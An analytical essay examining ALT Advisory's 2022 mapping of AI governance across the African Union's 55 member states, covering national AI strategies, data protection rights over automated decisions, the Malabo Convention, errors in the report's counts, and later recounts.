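# ALT Advisory's "AI Governance in Africa": a mapping of national AI strategies and laws

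## Who made the mapping, and what African AI governance looked like before it

ALT Advisory's *AI governance in Africa* (2022) is a thirteen-page report on what African governments had done by mid-2022 to steer or restrain artificial intelligence (AI). ALT Advisory is a public interest advisory firm in South Africa. Its researchers asked the same six questions about each of the 55 member states of the African Union (AU), including whether the country had an AI law, a national AI strategy or an expert advisory body on AI. The mapping consists of a table of the answers and the findings drawn from it. The researchers also described the treaties, declarations and resolutions that African states had jointly agreed.

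They recorded whether an instrument existed and left its contents for later reports. A weak strategy and a strong one therefore count the same.

### The firm and its project

ALT Advisory is the trading name of Applied Law & Technology (Pty) Ltd. Its entry in DevelopmentAid's directory of aid contractors, *Applied Law & Technology (Pty) Ltd (t/a ALT Advisory)*, describes it as a collective of public interest lawyers, researchers and technologists that has worked in 24 countries since 2017.

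ALT Advisory has a sister law firm, Power Singh Inc., which Michael Power and Avani Singh founded and which opened in Johannesburg in June 2018. The two firms split the work from the start. *Welcome to Power Singh Inc* (2018) explained that the law firm would litigate and give legal opinions, while its association with ALT Advisory added commissioned research, training and technology. The law firm later became Power & Associates (2023) and, after an alliance with a Kenyan firm, Mute & Songa Advocates, now practises as Power Law Africa (2025). All three names appear in connection with the mapping and its authors.

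The same directors run ALT Advisory and the South African law office, according to Power Law Africa. ALT Advisory puts up to 33% of its annual profits, along with staff time, into the law office's public interest work because the directors think donors alone cannot pay for enough test cases. Tina Power has been managing director of both firms since April 2026, according to Power Law Africa's *Tina Power appointed as our new Managing Director* (2026). The mapping was therefore made by human rights lawyers and researchers whose sister firm takes cases to court, rather than by a government agency or university department.

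ALT Advisory published the report under ALT AI, a special project with its own website that set out to protect fundamental rights as AI spreads. In 2019, the firm had launched another special project, Data Protection Africa, an online resource on the continent's privacy laws. That earlier work probably helped with the question on data protection law, one of the report's six.

Tara Davis, Murray Hunter, Zahra Abba Omar and Wendy Trott did the research. Davis and Hunter were senior associates at ALT Advisory at the time. Davis later signed an article with Trott as an attorney of the law firm, which suggests that staff move easily between the firm and ALT Advisory.

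Funding for the mapping came through the Africa Digital Rights Fund, a small-grants programme run by the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital policy organisation. CIPESA started the fund in April 2019, and its recent grants range from $5,000 to $25,000 (CIPESA and Kalemera, *CIPESA Announces Largest ADRF Grants*). ALT Advisory won its AI grant in the fifth round, when thirteen organisations shared $150,000, averaging about $11,500 each. A budget of that size covers desk research but not interviews with officials in 55 capitals.

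The firm had also promised to do something rather different with the grant. In CIPESA's announcement of the round, Ashnah Kalemera wrote that ALT Advisory would map uses of AI by companies and public bodies in South Africa, and develop a way to assess such uses across the region against human rights. The findings would go into a web resource, followed by workshops and perhaps later a complaints mechanism, a model law or strategic litigation. The plan, as Kalemera described it, did not include a table of laws and strategies for the whole continent. The South African part of the work appears in a companion piece that Davis and Hunter published in the same month as the mapping.

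The September 2022 edition of the mapping is the latest located. Davis and Trott were still citing it in 2024.

### Why the researchers wanted a count

The report opens with four uses of AI in Africa. In Togo, the government had used AI to find the poorest cantons for social payments, and in Zambia a tool was helping to spot false information during elections. But fighters in Libya had reportedly used autonomous weapons, and Zimbabwe was allegedly rolling out national facial recognition. ALT Advisory concluded that AI was already being used in Africa, for good and ill, and that much of it came from companies in the global north over which African voters have little control.

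Figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, made Africa look late to AI policy. The OECD counted 60 countries that had launched more than 700 AI policy initiatives since 2017, and only five of those countries were African. In 2019, 42 countries, none of them African, adopted the OECD's principles on AI, the first policy guidelines on the subject agreed between governments.

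The other comparison came from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that ranks governments by how ready they are to use AI in public services. Its 2021 index covered 160 countries. The 41 from Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 31.61 points out of 100, compared with a world average of 47.

These numbers date from 2021 and 2022, and even for those years they support the case unevenly. The Oxford Insights score measures readiness to use AI, not to control it, so a government could score well without any safeguards. The score also leaves out North Africa, including Egypt and Morocco, two of the four countries that the mapping later credited with a national AI strategy. The OECD count is more relevant because it covers policies, but it groups binding rules with research grants and speeches of intent. Neither figure shows which African countries had a law and which had only a plan, and the researchers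 set out to fill that gap.

### Laws, strategies, drafts and expert bodies

The mapping depends on keeping a few kinds of instrument apart.

A law is a binding rule that parliament passes or that a regulator issues under powers parliament has granted. A person or company that breaks it can face a penalty or a court order. In the mapping, *dedicated AI legislation* means a law made specifically to govern AI. A general law on privacy or consumer credit may also apply to AI systems, but it does not count as dedicated.

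A *national AI strategy* is a government's adopted plan for what it wants from AI, which sectors come first, and what it intends to build or fund. Nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. Mauritius has produced both a strategy and binding rules. Its 2018 strategy called for a code of ethics and raised the possibility of amending the data protection law, but neither proposal was binding. In 2021 its financial regulator issued rules for firms that use AI to give investment advice or manage portfolios, and those firms must now hold a licence and keep details of their algorithms. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*, Davis and Trott (2024) argue for national legislation because it is binding, unlike guidelines and declarations.

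A *draft policy* is an intermediate stage, and the researchers included white and green papers in this category. In countries that follow British practice, a green paper presents options for discussion and a white paper sets out what the government proposes to do. A draft policy could come before a strategy or add detail to an existing one, so a country need not go through the stages in a fixed order.

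An *expert body* is a group, such as a commission, taskforce or council, that a government sets up to guide its adoption of AI. Some of these bodies write rules. Egypt's strategy, for instance, proposed that its National Council for Artificial Intelligence develop legislation and publish ethical guidelines. Others meet, report and dissolve. Having an expert body shows that a government is paying attention to AI, but it is weak evidence that the government controls how AI is used.

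The remaining idea is a right concerning *automated decision-making*, and it comes from data protection law, the rules on how organisations may collect and use personal information. If a bank's software scores an applicant's records and refuses a loan without any employee looking at the file, such a right lets the applicant object to the decision being made that way. Davis and Hunter (2022), in *Testing the transparency gap in AI and data protection*, use the loan example to explain the version in South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). They also point out that the Act does not require anyone to tell the applicant that a machine made the decision, so the applicant may never learn that they could have used the right.

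The right applies to decisions about individuals made without a human, whether or not they involve AI, so it covers a crude scoring formula as much as a neural network. It does not cover AI that makes no such decisions. Zambia's tool for finding election falsehoods, for example, would most likely fall outside it because the tool sorts claims rather than people.

### What the continent had agreed by 2022

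When the researchers finished their work in June 2022, no continental instrument in force imposed AI obligations on African states, though there had been several promises to work on the matter. The AU's AI strategy did not come out until 2024.

In the 2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration, the AU's ministers for communications and information technology agreed to set up a working group on AI. The group was to study whether Africa should take a common position, plan training across the continent, and create a think tank to recommend projects in line with Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan. The working group elected Egypt as chair, Uganda as vice chair and Djibouti as rapporteur. It could make recommendations but had no power to make rules.

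A second effort began in 2020, when South Africa chaired the AU and President Cyril Ramaphosa called for a unified regional approach. South Africa began drafting an AI blueprint with the Smart Africa Alliance, a partnership of African governments on digital development. The blueprint was to describe the main opportunities and risks and give member states recommendations for their own policies. In September 2022, ALT Advisory had only reports that the blueprint would go before the AU soon.

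The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's human rights charter, brought human rights into African AI governance when it adopted Resolution 473 in February 2021. In it, the commission called on states to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI and asked the AU and regional bodies to develop rules too. This is the most demanding language in the group, but Davis and Trott class the resolution among non-binding guidelines, so states are free to disregard it. Its full title includes "the need to undertake a study", which was the part the commission could deliver itself. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the African Commission on Human and Peoples Rights* records a $100,000 grant to the University of Pretoria for that work, running from July 2022 to December 2024. The study has since been published, and IFEX's *ACHPR study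 charts path for ethical AI in Africa* summarises it as an account of both the promise and the dangers of AI for rights on the continent.

Some African governments went further on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated, and asked for a treaty. At a United Nations meeting in April 2018, Ghana, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe were among the states that recommended a legally binding instrument. ALT Advisory presents this as one area where African countries had shown an intent to develop regional and global regulation. That may be generous, since it names only six of 55 countries and they had only made a recommendation. But it does show that these governments were willing to accept binding rules where the harm was plain enough.

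### The Malabo Convention

One binding text was older than all of these. The AU adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. The treaty covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. Its chapter on data obliges each state party to create a legal framework for privacy (Article 8) and an independent authority to enforce it (Article 11) (African Union, 2014). Article 9 extends the rules to automated processing, and so to AI, though the drafters were not writing about AI as such.

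Article 14.5, the most relevant provision here, gives everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely on automated processing of data". The right applies only if the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them significantly and to a substantial degree, and if the purpose of the processing is to evaluate some personal aspect of them. Because of the word "solely", a bank that has a clerk approve each of the software's refusals could argue that the article no longer applies, even if the clerk never overrules the software.

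None of this was in force when the mapping appeared. The treaty needed fifteen ratifications, and ALT Advisory counted thirteen as of March 2022. The African Union's status list (2024) confirms that count, showing that Niger deposited the thirteenth on 16 March 2022. Côte d'Ivoire followed in April 2023 and Mauritania on 9 May 2023. The treaty entered into force thirty days later, on 8 June 2023, as EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* confirms. This was nine years after its adoption and about nine months after the mapping came out, so the report's statement that Malabo was not yet in force is out of date.

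When the treaty entered into force, its data protection duties bound only "State Parties", meaning member states that had ratified or acceded to it. There were fifteen in June 2023 and sixteen by July 2024, after São Tomé and Príncipe joined. Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia were not among them, although South Africa and Nigeria had signed without ratifying. The report describes the treaty more broadly, as a mandate for "every state" to set up a data protection framework. Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023), the sister law firm's note on the fifteenth ratification, repeats the point and puts all 55 member states under a duty to pass conforming laws.

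In its note, the law firm also criticizes the treaty's lack of detail and of any enforcement mechanism, and recommends that the AU draw up a plan to fill gaps, including human rights protection in the use of AI. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, questions whether a text drafted in 2011 is still suitable, and whether it was wise to cover three subjects in one treaty when many countries have since passed separate laws on them.

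Ratification was also a poor guide to a country's domestic law. Mozambique and Namibia had both ratified by early 2020, but according to the 2022 mapping, neither had a data protection law that addressed automated decisions. South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria had such laws, according to the mapping, but had not ratified.

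## The 2022 mapping: six questions put to 55 countries

The researchers at ALT Advisory drew up their questions after reading the AI instruments that African countries already had and looking at tools used elsewhere. For each country they asked:

1. Does it have dedicated AI legislation?
2. Does its data protection law give people rights over automated decisions?
3. Does it have a national AI strategy?
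4. Does it have a draft policy, or a white or green paper, that leads towards a strategy or builds on one?
5. Has it set up an expert commission, taskforce or similar body on AI?
6. Is AI a priority in its current national development plan, the government's multi-year statement of economic and social aims?

The researchers used only public information and wrote Yes only where they had found the document or a verifiable news report pointing to one. A Yes is therefore fairly reliable, but a No may mean only that the researchers could not find the country's instrument. They wrote Unknown only twice, for the data protection laws of Egypt and Equatorial Guinea, and did not define Partial.

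Accepting news reports as evidence also led to at least one doubtful Yes. Tunisia is the only country with a Yes for a draft policy, but ALT Advisory wrote that it "appears to be in the process of developing" one. Davis and Trott later cited a February 2022 news story for this, about four ministries mobilising in support of AI. Tunisia may only have intended to write a draft.

### The results

The table below names every country with an answer other than No. The long row follows the AU's five regions.

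| Indicator | Yes | Partial | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI legislation | None | Mauritius | None |
| Data protection law addresses automated decisions | 30. North: Algeria, Mauritania, Morocco, Tunisia. West: Benin, Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Senegal, Togo. Central: Gabon, Republic of Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe. East: Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Rwanda, Uganda. Southern: Angola, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, South Africa, Zambia, Zimbabwe | The Gambia | Egypt, Equatorial Guinea |
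| National AI strategy | 4: Egypt, Mauritius, Morocco, Sierra Leone | Uganda | None |
| Draft policy on AI | 1: Tunisia | None | None |
| Expert body on AI | 14: Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia, Benin, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Rwanda, Uganda, Namibia, South Africa | None | None |
| AI a priority in the development plan | 6: Algeria, Morocco, Sierra Leone, Mauritius, Seychelles, Zimbabwe | Gabon, Nigeria, Togo, Uganda | None |

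Of the 330 answers, 266 are No and 55 are Yes. Twenty countries have no Yes, and another 19 have a single Yes, for their data protection law. The remaining 16 have a Yes on at least one question specifically about AI. Mauritius and Morocco have the most Yes answers, with four each.

### Mauritius, Uganda and South Africa

Mauritius came closest to having an AI law. Its Financial Services Commission issued rules on automated investment advice, *The Financial Services (Robotic and Artificial Intelligence Enabled Advisory Services) Rules 2021*, which took effect on 12 June 2021. Firms already offering such services had three months to apply for a licence, and missing the deadline was an offence.

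A licensed firm's board must make sure that the algorithms keep working as intended and that staff test them through periodic and random reviews. Independent evaluators approved by the regulator must report on the algorithms and software at least every two years and after any material change. The firm must keep a copy of its advice and the client information it was based on, check that the advice suits the client, and carry at least 2 million rupees of professional indemnity insurance.

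"Partial" seems the right answer for Mauritius. Its rules cover only one part of finance, so a bank that uses AI to refuse loans falls outside them. They also apply to advice from "a computer program and/or artificial intelligence enabled algorithms", so a firm may need the licence even if it doesn't use AI. The Financial Services Commission said the licence was meant to make new services available while protecting clients and the public.

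Mauritius has a No for a draft policy, but it had already adopted its strategy in 2018. A country's total number of Yes answers does not work as a score, because a government that finishes its strategy and retires the draft gains one Yes and loses another.

Uganda's ratings are harder to justify. It has a Yes for data protection and for an expert body, and a Partial for both its strategy and its development plan. The strategy is *Uganda's National 4IR Strategy*, from the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance. "4IR" stands for the fourth industrial revolution, a loose name for new digital, physical and biological technologies. The strategy covers AI alongside blockchain, 3D printing, self-driving vehicles and bioprinting. Its targets include 300,000 new earning opportunities and farm gains worth 2% of GDP a year, to which AI would contribute along with drones, sensors and mobile apps.

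Partial is a sensible answer for a document like that, and later events support it. Musenze (2025), in *Uganda to develop national artificial intelligence policy*, reported that the same ministry had announced work on the country's "first-ever" AI policy. The expert body is presumably the taskforce that President Museveni set up in 2018, which covered the fourth industrial revolution as a whole. If a strategy that broad is marked Partial, the taskforce that called for it should have been too.

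South Africa has two Yes answers, for its data protection law and its expert body, and four Nos. The first Yes rests on section 71 of POPIA, which makes exceptions for some contracts and for industries with a code of conduct. The Nos are more surprising, because South Africa was leading work on an AI blueprint for the whole continent at the time but had no strategy of its own. Its 2019 white paper on science, technology and innovation does discuss AI, including the danger of building gender bias into AI systems, but the researchers still gave it a No. This is defensible, because the question asks for a paper on AI, but Uganda got a Partial for an equally broad strategy.

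### Where the figures disagree

The text of ALT Advisory's report gives 13 expert bodies, but its table lists 14. Power Singh Inc.'s *New report maps the state of AI governance in Africa* (2022), which announced the report, repeated the figure of 13. Davis and Trott also repeated it in 2024, but their footnote names the same 14 countries as the table, so 13 is almost certainly a miscount. The report's charts for expert bodies and development plans are also wrong. Both show the percentages from the strategy chart, 91% No and 7% Yes, but the table gives 25% Yes for expert bodies and 11% Yes for plans.

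A more serious problem is that the data protection percentages add up to 104%. ALT Advisory reports that 55% of African countries have a data protection law that gives some right over automated decisions, 35% have no data protection law in force, and 14% have a law that does not address the subject. No country should be in two of these groups, but they come to roughly 30, 19 and 8 countries, or 57 out of 55, before counting The Gambia's Partial and the two Unknowns. The first figure matches the table's 30 Yes answers, and Davis and Trott list the same 30 countries.

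Some countries were probably counted twice. Davis and Trott describe the 30 laws as "draft or in-force", so a country with only a draft could be counted in both the 55% and the 35% without a law in force. If five of the 30 were drafts, the figures would add up to 55 countries: 25 with the right in force, 8 with a law that leaves it out, 19 with no law in force, and 3 unclear cases. Neither publication says which laws were drafts, so this is a guess from the arithmetic. If it is correct, about 45% of African countries had such a right in force in mid-2022, and the headline figure of 55% is too high. The firm also counted 25 in a later recount, published in Data Protection Africa's *Which African data protection laws regulate AI?*

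The conclusion of the 2022 report counts "55 initiatives or responses" to AI, 30 of them in data protection. This is the number of Yes answers in the table. It matches the number of AU member states by coincidence, so a hurried reader could easily take it to mean one initiative per country. The total also depends on counting 14 expert bodies, since with 13 it would be 54. The word "initiatives" overstates some entries, because a mention of AI in a development plan counts as much as an act of parliament.

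### What governments told UNESCO

ALT Advisory compared its results with a survey by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The survey recorded much more activity. Of the 32 African countries that responded, 13 reported that they had launched an AI strategy, 13 that they had an AI policy, and 21 that AI was a priority in their development plan. ALT Advisory looked at 55 countries and found four strategies, one draft policy and six development plans that made AI a priority. It nevertheless wrote that its findings "complement" the survey.

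*Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021) names the countries behind each figure, so its answers can be compared with the mapping's country by country. Of the 13 countries that reported a strategy, ALT Advisory gave Egypt and Sierra Leone a Yes and Uganda a Partial. It gave the other ten a No: Senegal, Ghana, The Gambia, Cameroon, the Republic of Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe, Madagascar, Eswatini, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Mauritius and Morocco, the other two countries with a strategy in the mapping, did not respond to the survey. The gap is wider on development plans. Of the 21 countries that reported AI as a priority, only Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe have a Yes in the mapping, and Uganda has a Partial.

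The survey ran from March to June 2020, two years before ALT Advisory finished its research. A strategy that existed in 2020 should have been easier to find by 2022, which makes the disagreement harder to explain.

Part of the gap is explained by who answered. UNESCO sent the questionnaire through its national commissions, and the people who completed it varied widely. Eswatini's reply came from a university department of journalism, and São Tomé and Príncipe's from the ministry of tourism, culture, commerce and industry. Sibal and Neupane acknowledge that some respondents may not have known enough to answer every question with authority. But the government departments responsible for information technology in Cameroon, The Gambia and Madagascar also reported strategies that ALT Advisory did not find, so respondents' lack of knowledge cannot account for the whole gap.

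Loose use of the word "strategy" probably explains more of it. The survey also lists ten of the 13 countries that reported a strategy as having an agency working on particular priorities but no coordinated response across ministries yet. A country that had adopted a national AI strategy would presumably have such a response. Some respondents may have counted a digital strategy that mentions AI, or a plan still in preparation.

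Respondents also sometimes claimed less than the documents show. Seychelles' ICT department took part in the survey, but Seychelles is not among the 21 countries that reported AI as a planning priority. ALT Advisory nevertheless gave the country's development plan a Yes. The plan may have changed between 2020 and 2022, or the official may not have had a copy available.

Checking documents also produces errors, because a researcher in Johannesburg will miss a strategy that a cabinet has approved but not published, or one that exists only on paper in a ministry. From this possibility, ALT Advisory drew the strong conclusion that many African AI initiatives were not yet public, either because governments were working on them out of sight or because progress had been slow. It called this "deeply concerning" because of the implied lack of public participation and oversight.

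I would not go as far on this evidence.

The survey answers may have been wrong, in which case there was no strategy to keep from the public. A missing final document is also weak evidence about whether a government consulted anyone. Uganda's ministry describes broad consultation behind its 4IR strategy, and the Mauritian regulator published a consultation paper in October 2020, eight months before it made its rules. The worry is sound for any strategy that a government has adopted and kept to itself, since nobody outside can hold the government to it, but the mapping cannot show how many of those there were.

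### What a Yes leaves out

Benin and South Africa both have a Yes for their data protection laws. Under Benin's law, as Davis and Trott describe it, an organisation must tell people when a machine has made a decision about them and explain the logic behind it. It also needs the data protection authority's approval before it uses automated processing that could exclude someone from a right, a service or a contract. South Africa's law doesn't require organisations to tell people when a machine has made a decision about them.

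Egypt and Uganda likewise both get a Yes for having an expert body. According to Sibal and Neupane, Egypt's council is responsible for supervising the national AI strategy and is led by the ICT minister, with members from ministries including defence, interior and foreign affairs. Uganda's taskforce had an advisory role.

None of the six questions covers enforcement, such as whether a regulator has staff, has investigated a complaint or has ever fined anyone. ALT Advisory concedes part of this in its conclusion, writing that numbers alone cannot measure progress and that the quality and reasoning of a policy matter equally. It also points to a shortage of AI expertise in governments, parliaments and courts, which the table does not record.

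Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) scores each country out of 24 instead of giving yes-or-no answers, using criteria that include legal frameworks, ethics, monitoring and international cooperation. Such a score can separate a strong framework from a weak one, but readers have to trust the scorer's judgement. Yes-or-no answers are cruder but much easier to check. Anyone with the table can spot the missing fourteenth expert body in a few minutes, and anyone who knows of a Ghanaian strategy from before June 2022 can show that the table's No for Ghana is wrong.

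### The case against looking for AI laws

Five of the six questions are about things made specifically for AI. Critics usually call this approach AI exceptionalism, which means treating AI as so unlike earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. Governments that think this way may overlook regulators who already deal with software, data and automated systems. They may create new bodies with overlapping jobs, rely on outside consultants to design them, and lose what their own officials have learned from earlier technologies.

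African countries have experience governing automated systems and computer models. Under Botswana's 2014 law on electronic transactions, the person for whom an automated system was programmed is generally responsible for the messages it sends, unless the system malfunctioned. A South African code of practice on air pollution specifies which computer models are acceptable and requires enough disclosure for officials to judge the results. Many African banks have procedures for testing the statistical models they use to estimate risk. The mapping doesn't count any of these measures, although they could all apply to AI.

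The data protection question partly answers the objection, because it counts a general law even if the law never mentions AI. It accounts for 30 of the 55 Yes answers. Without it, 39 countries would have no Yes answers, instead of 20. But it covers only one right in one kind of law, and leaves out consumer protection, competition, banking and discrimination law.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) suggests that this omission matters. It examines how ready companies in four large economies, South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, were for the European Union's AI law. In all four, rules on data protection, finance, cybersecurity and consumer protection already covered some uses of AI, and the main difficulty was often fragmentation rather than a complete lack of regulation. A bank might assess privacy under one law, operational risk under another and cybersecurity under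 a third, with nobody looking at the AI system as a whole. The study describes the law in 2026 and concerns European compliance, so it cannot correct the 2022 table, but it shows why a No for dedicated AI legislation should not be read as "unregulated".

ALT Advisory itself adopts that reading once. After quoting UNESCO on the need for legal protection against algorithmic bias and discrimination, it states that such protection does not exist in Africa, though none of its six questions tested this. In the UNESCO survey, nine countries, including Rwanda, Senegal and Angola, reported having it. Those answers deserve the same suspicion as the reported strategies, but checking them would have meant reading equality and consumer law as well as looking for AI laws.

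## Data protection law as the main form of AI regulation: the findings tested, 2022 to 2024

More than half of what ALT Advisory counted as AI governance in 2022 was data protection law. The firm concluded that governing AI this way "likely falls short of the protections required", but gave little argument for that at the time. Its researchers returned to the question with a test of South African companies in 2022 and a legal article in 2024.

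### Asking companies how they use AI

*Failure to Access* (2022), the companion study to the mapping, tested the findings. The researchers used POPIA and South Africa's access to information law to ask 14 leading companies in financial services, retail and e-commerce how they used AI to profile customers. Each company had at least one of the researchers as a customer. The researchers also put the question to the Departments of Home Affairs and Health.

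Davis and Hunter reported that nearly a third of the companies never replied and only half gave a substantive answer. The financial companies generally confirmed that they processed personal information automatically, but too vaguely for the researchers to learn what had been done with their own information. One major bank sent the request to its fraud department, and another briefly sent it to internal human resources. Home Affairs had not added data protection to its public guide to such requests, and Health had not published a guide.

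Fourteen hand-picked companies are too few for the proportions to mean much. "Nearly a third" is probably four companies, and one more reply would have reduced the share from 29% to 21%. POPIA's grace period had ended only in July 2021, so some of the confusion may have been temporary. A vague answer also does not show that a company made an unlawful decision. The study is better evidence about the request procedure. The companies were large, and the people asking were specialists in data protection law. If these specialists could not find out how a bank had profiled them, an ordinary customer probably could not either.

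Some companies may be unable to explain the algorithms they use, and a right of access is not much use against them. Davis and Hunter describe a 2021 inquiry into racial bias in how South African medical schemes paid doctors. Two of the three schemes under investigation could not explain their algorithms because they rented the software from an international provider.

### Guesses and anonymous records

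Davis and Trott then examined POPIA. The Act clearly applies to some AI, because it covers automated processing and defines processing to include collecting, merging and using personal information. A company therefore comes under the Act when it assembles people's data to train a model or applies the model to a particular person. The Act's requirements for the information a model produces are much less clear.

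When a shop's software infers a customer's gender from her purchases, POPIA leaves unclear whether the inference is new personal information with its own conditions for lawful use. The customer can hardly control an inference she doesn't know about. Such inferences are also only probable, so a shop that makes thousands of them will hold many false ones, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's rules on data quality.

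POPIA does not apply to de-identified information, meaning records that cannot be used to identify someone by a "reasonably foreseeable method". Davis and Trott point out that the Act does not specify whose methods count. A hospital might be unable to re-identify its own records, while a company that obtained them could do so by matching them with other data. If only the hospital's abilities matter, the Act would not cover the records even when such a company held them. But very few records would count as de-identified if the test were what the most capable AI company could do.

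South African courts are already considering a simpler version of this question. The Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, ordered the education department to stop publishing school-leaving results in newspapers. The High Court upheld the department's appeal, finding that the way the results were published did not involve personally identifiable information, according to the Information Regulator's *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026). Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a law professor and former member of the regulator, thinks an examination number is personal information and that the judges may have got it wrong (Mzekandaba, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*, 2026). The regulator has appealed. If the ruling stands, companies may more easily argue that POPIA doesn't cover data attached to a number instead of a name.

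### Section 71 and the refused loan

Section 71 is the only provision in POPIA that deals explicitly with automated decisions. It applies when a decision has legal consequences for a person or substantially affects them, and is based solely on automated processing intended to profile them. The profile may cover, for example, their performance at work, creditworthiness, health, location or conduct.

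Davis and Trott find almost every part of this test unclear, including what counts as a profile. South Africa allocates some school places automatically, according to CIPIT (2024), a Kenyan research centre. The allocation matters a great deal to a family, but if the software only matches a child's address to a nearby school, it is unclear whether that counts as profiling.

A bank that lets software refuse loans is a clearer case, since the software assesses creditworthiness. But section 71 has an exception for contracts. Novazi (2025) explains in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* that a company may make an automated decision in connection with a contract if it has met the person's request or taken appropriate measures to protect their legitimate interests. A bank that refuses a loan has not met the applicant's request, so it would have to rely on the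 protective measures. These include giving the applicant enough information about the software's logic to argue against the decision. Section 71 also exempts decisions governed by a law or code of conduct with suitable protections. Davis and Trott reported that codes for banks and credit bureaus existed but were unpublished.

Section 71, like the Malabo Convention, uses the word "solely", so the bank could again try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve each refusal. Davis and Trott could not say whether that would work. European guidance, which Novazi cites, treats human involvement as real only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome. South Africa's regulator could adopt that test now, but it may not be enough. Novazi also cites research suggesting that reviewers often lack the time, expertise or incentive to challenge a recommendation. A regulator would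 learn more from how often reviewers overrule the software than from their job descriptions.

Novazi also considers whether section 71 is a ban or only a right to object. If it is a ban, the bank breaks the law when it makes the decision, even if the applicant never complains. If it is only a right to object, the applicant has to object, which requires knowing that software made the decision.

Davis and Trott consider the right ineffective because there is no duty to tell applicants about automated decision-making. Novazi instead reads the protective measures in section 71 together with more general duties on data quality, documentation and notification, and finds a requirement to inform people that automated decision-making is taking place and how it works. Davis and Trott's reading seems safer, because the measures in section 71 belong to the contract exception and so do not create a duty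 to notify everyone. Novazi also recommends adding an explicit right to an explanation, which would be less necessary if the Act already gave people what they needed.

Benin's law relies less on the applicant because it has rules on prior approval and notice. The data protection authority must also approve automated processing that assesses people's social difficulties, and the law provides for a public list of the automated processing in use. An applicant in Cotonou should therefore learn about the bank's software without first having to suspect that the bank uses it. Davis and Trott describe these rules but do not report how the authority has applied them. Prior approval is a strong safeguard only if the authority's staff can understand the requests for approval and are willing to refuse some.

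Benin also makes it harder to generalise from South Africa. Davis and Trott suggest that their criticisms of POPIA would probably apply to other African laws with comparable provisions, but several of the laws they cite go further. For instance, Morocco requires organisations to notify the regulator before automated processing, and Cabo Verde gives people a right to know the logic involved.

### Counting the laws again

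Data Protection Africa later counted 25 countries, out of 36 with data protection laws, whose laws protect against automated processing, down from the mapping's 30. It counted another three as giving partial protection, and the other eight laws do not appear to regulate automated processing at all.

This count is undated, but it links to the September 2022 mapping, so it came later, though probably not by much. The mapping's percentages imply that about 36 countries had a data protection law in force in mid-2022. By 2024, Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had counted 39.

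Seven countries rated Yes in the 2022 table have a lower rating in the recount. Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Senegal and Tunisia dropped to no protection, and Botswana, Madagascar and Uganda dropped to partial protection.

New legislation probably doesn't explain these changes. Of those seven countries, only Botswana appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, which reviews recent changes and proposals across the continent. Botswana replaced its 2018 law in 2024, but the new Act filled gaps in the old one, which would be an odd reason to lower the country's rating. Draft laws don't explain the changes well either, because the recount treats all seven as countries with laws, and Madagascar's dates from 2014. Drafts could still explain some of the difference between the two totals if the 2022 table lists a Yes for a country that had only a bill.

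The researchers most likely read the same laws differently. Davis and Trott still listed all seven countries in 2024, but they counted any law with a provision that explicitly deals with automated decisions, even if it gives no one the right to refuse such a decision. The Botswana law they cite requires organisations to notify the regulator, and Madagascar's lets people know and contest the logic behind a decision. A stricter reader could reasonably call either provision partial.

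A change of reading could also explain why the 2022 percentages added up to 104%. ALT Advisory may have read the laws more strictly when calculating the percentage without the right than when compiling its table, and so counted countries such as Senegal both as having the right and as lacking it. The recount's totals are exactly those that would have made the 2022 figures add up if five of the 30 Yes answers had been drafts, but the Yes and partial countries do not match. Seven of the original 30 were rated lower in the recount, so at most 23 of them can be among its 25 Yes answers, and at least two must be new. The three partial countries are also different.

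Tsebee and Oloyede found the right in 35 of their 39 countries, ten more than Data Protection Africa's 25. Three additional laws can explain at most three of the ten.

| Count | Countries with a data protection law | Law covers automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| ALT Advisory, mid-2022 | About 36 in force | 30, possibly including drafts |
| Davis and Trott, March 2023 | 38, including drafts | 30, including drafts |
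| Data Protection Africa, undated | 36 | 25, plus 3 partial |
| IAPP, 2024 | 39 | 35 |

The IAPP figures are the latest full count found. They are reliable for the number of laws at that time, but they do not show that the right spread to more countries, because the counts use different tests. For a particular country, the law itself is a better source.

### What the authorities have done

Tsebee and Oloyede take a more favourable view of data protection law than ALT Advisory does. They argue that data protection authorities are increasingly able to act as proxy regulators of AI, and give examples from four countries. In 2019, Morocco's authority imposed a moratorium on facial recognition, which it later extended to the end of 2020. Mauritius published guidance on health data and AI in 2020. In 2023, Senegal's authority refused a company permission to monitor employees with facial recognition,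 and Kenya's authority suspended Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to give them a digital identity.

These cases weaken the general claim that data protection law falls short. Senegal is the strongest example, because Data Protection Africa counts its law among the eight that do not appear to regulate automated processing at all. Its authority still stopped the employer, because general privacy rules cover the collection of facial data. Counting only the laws that include a right on automated processing therefore understates what an authority can do.

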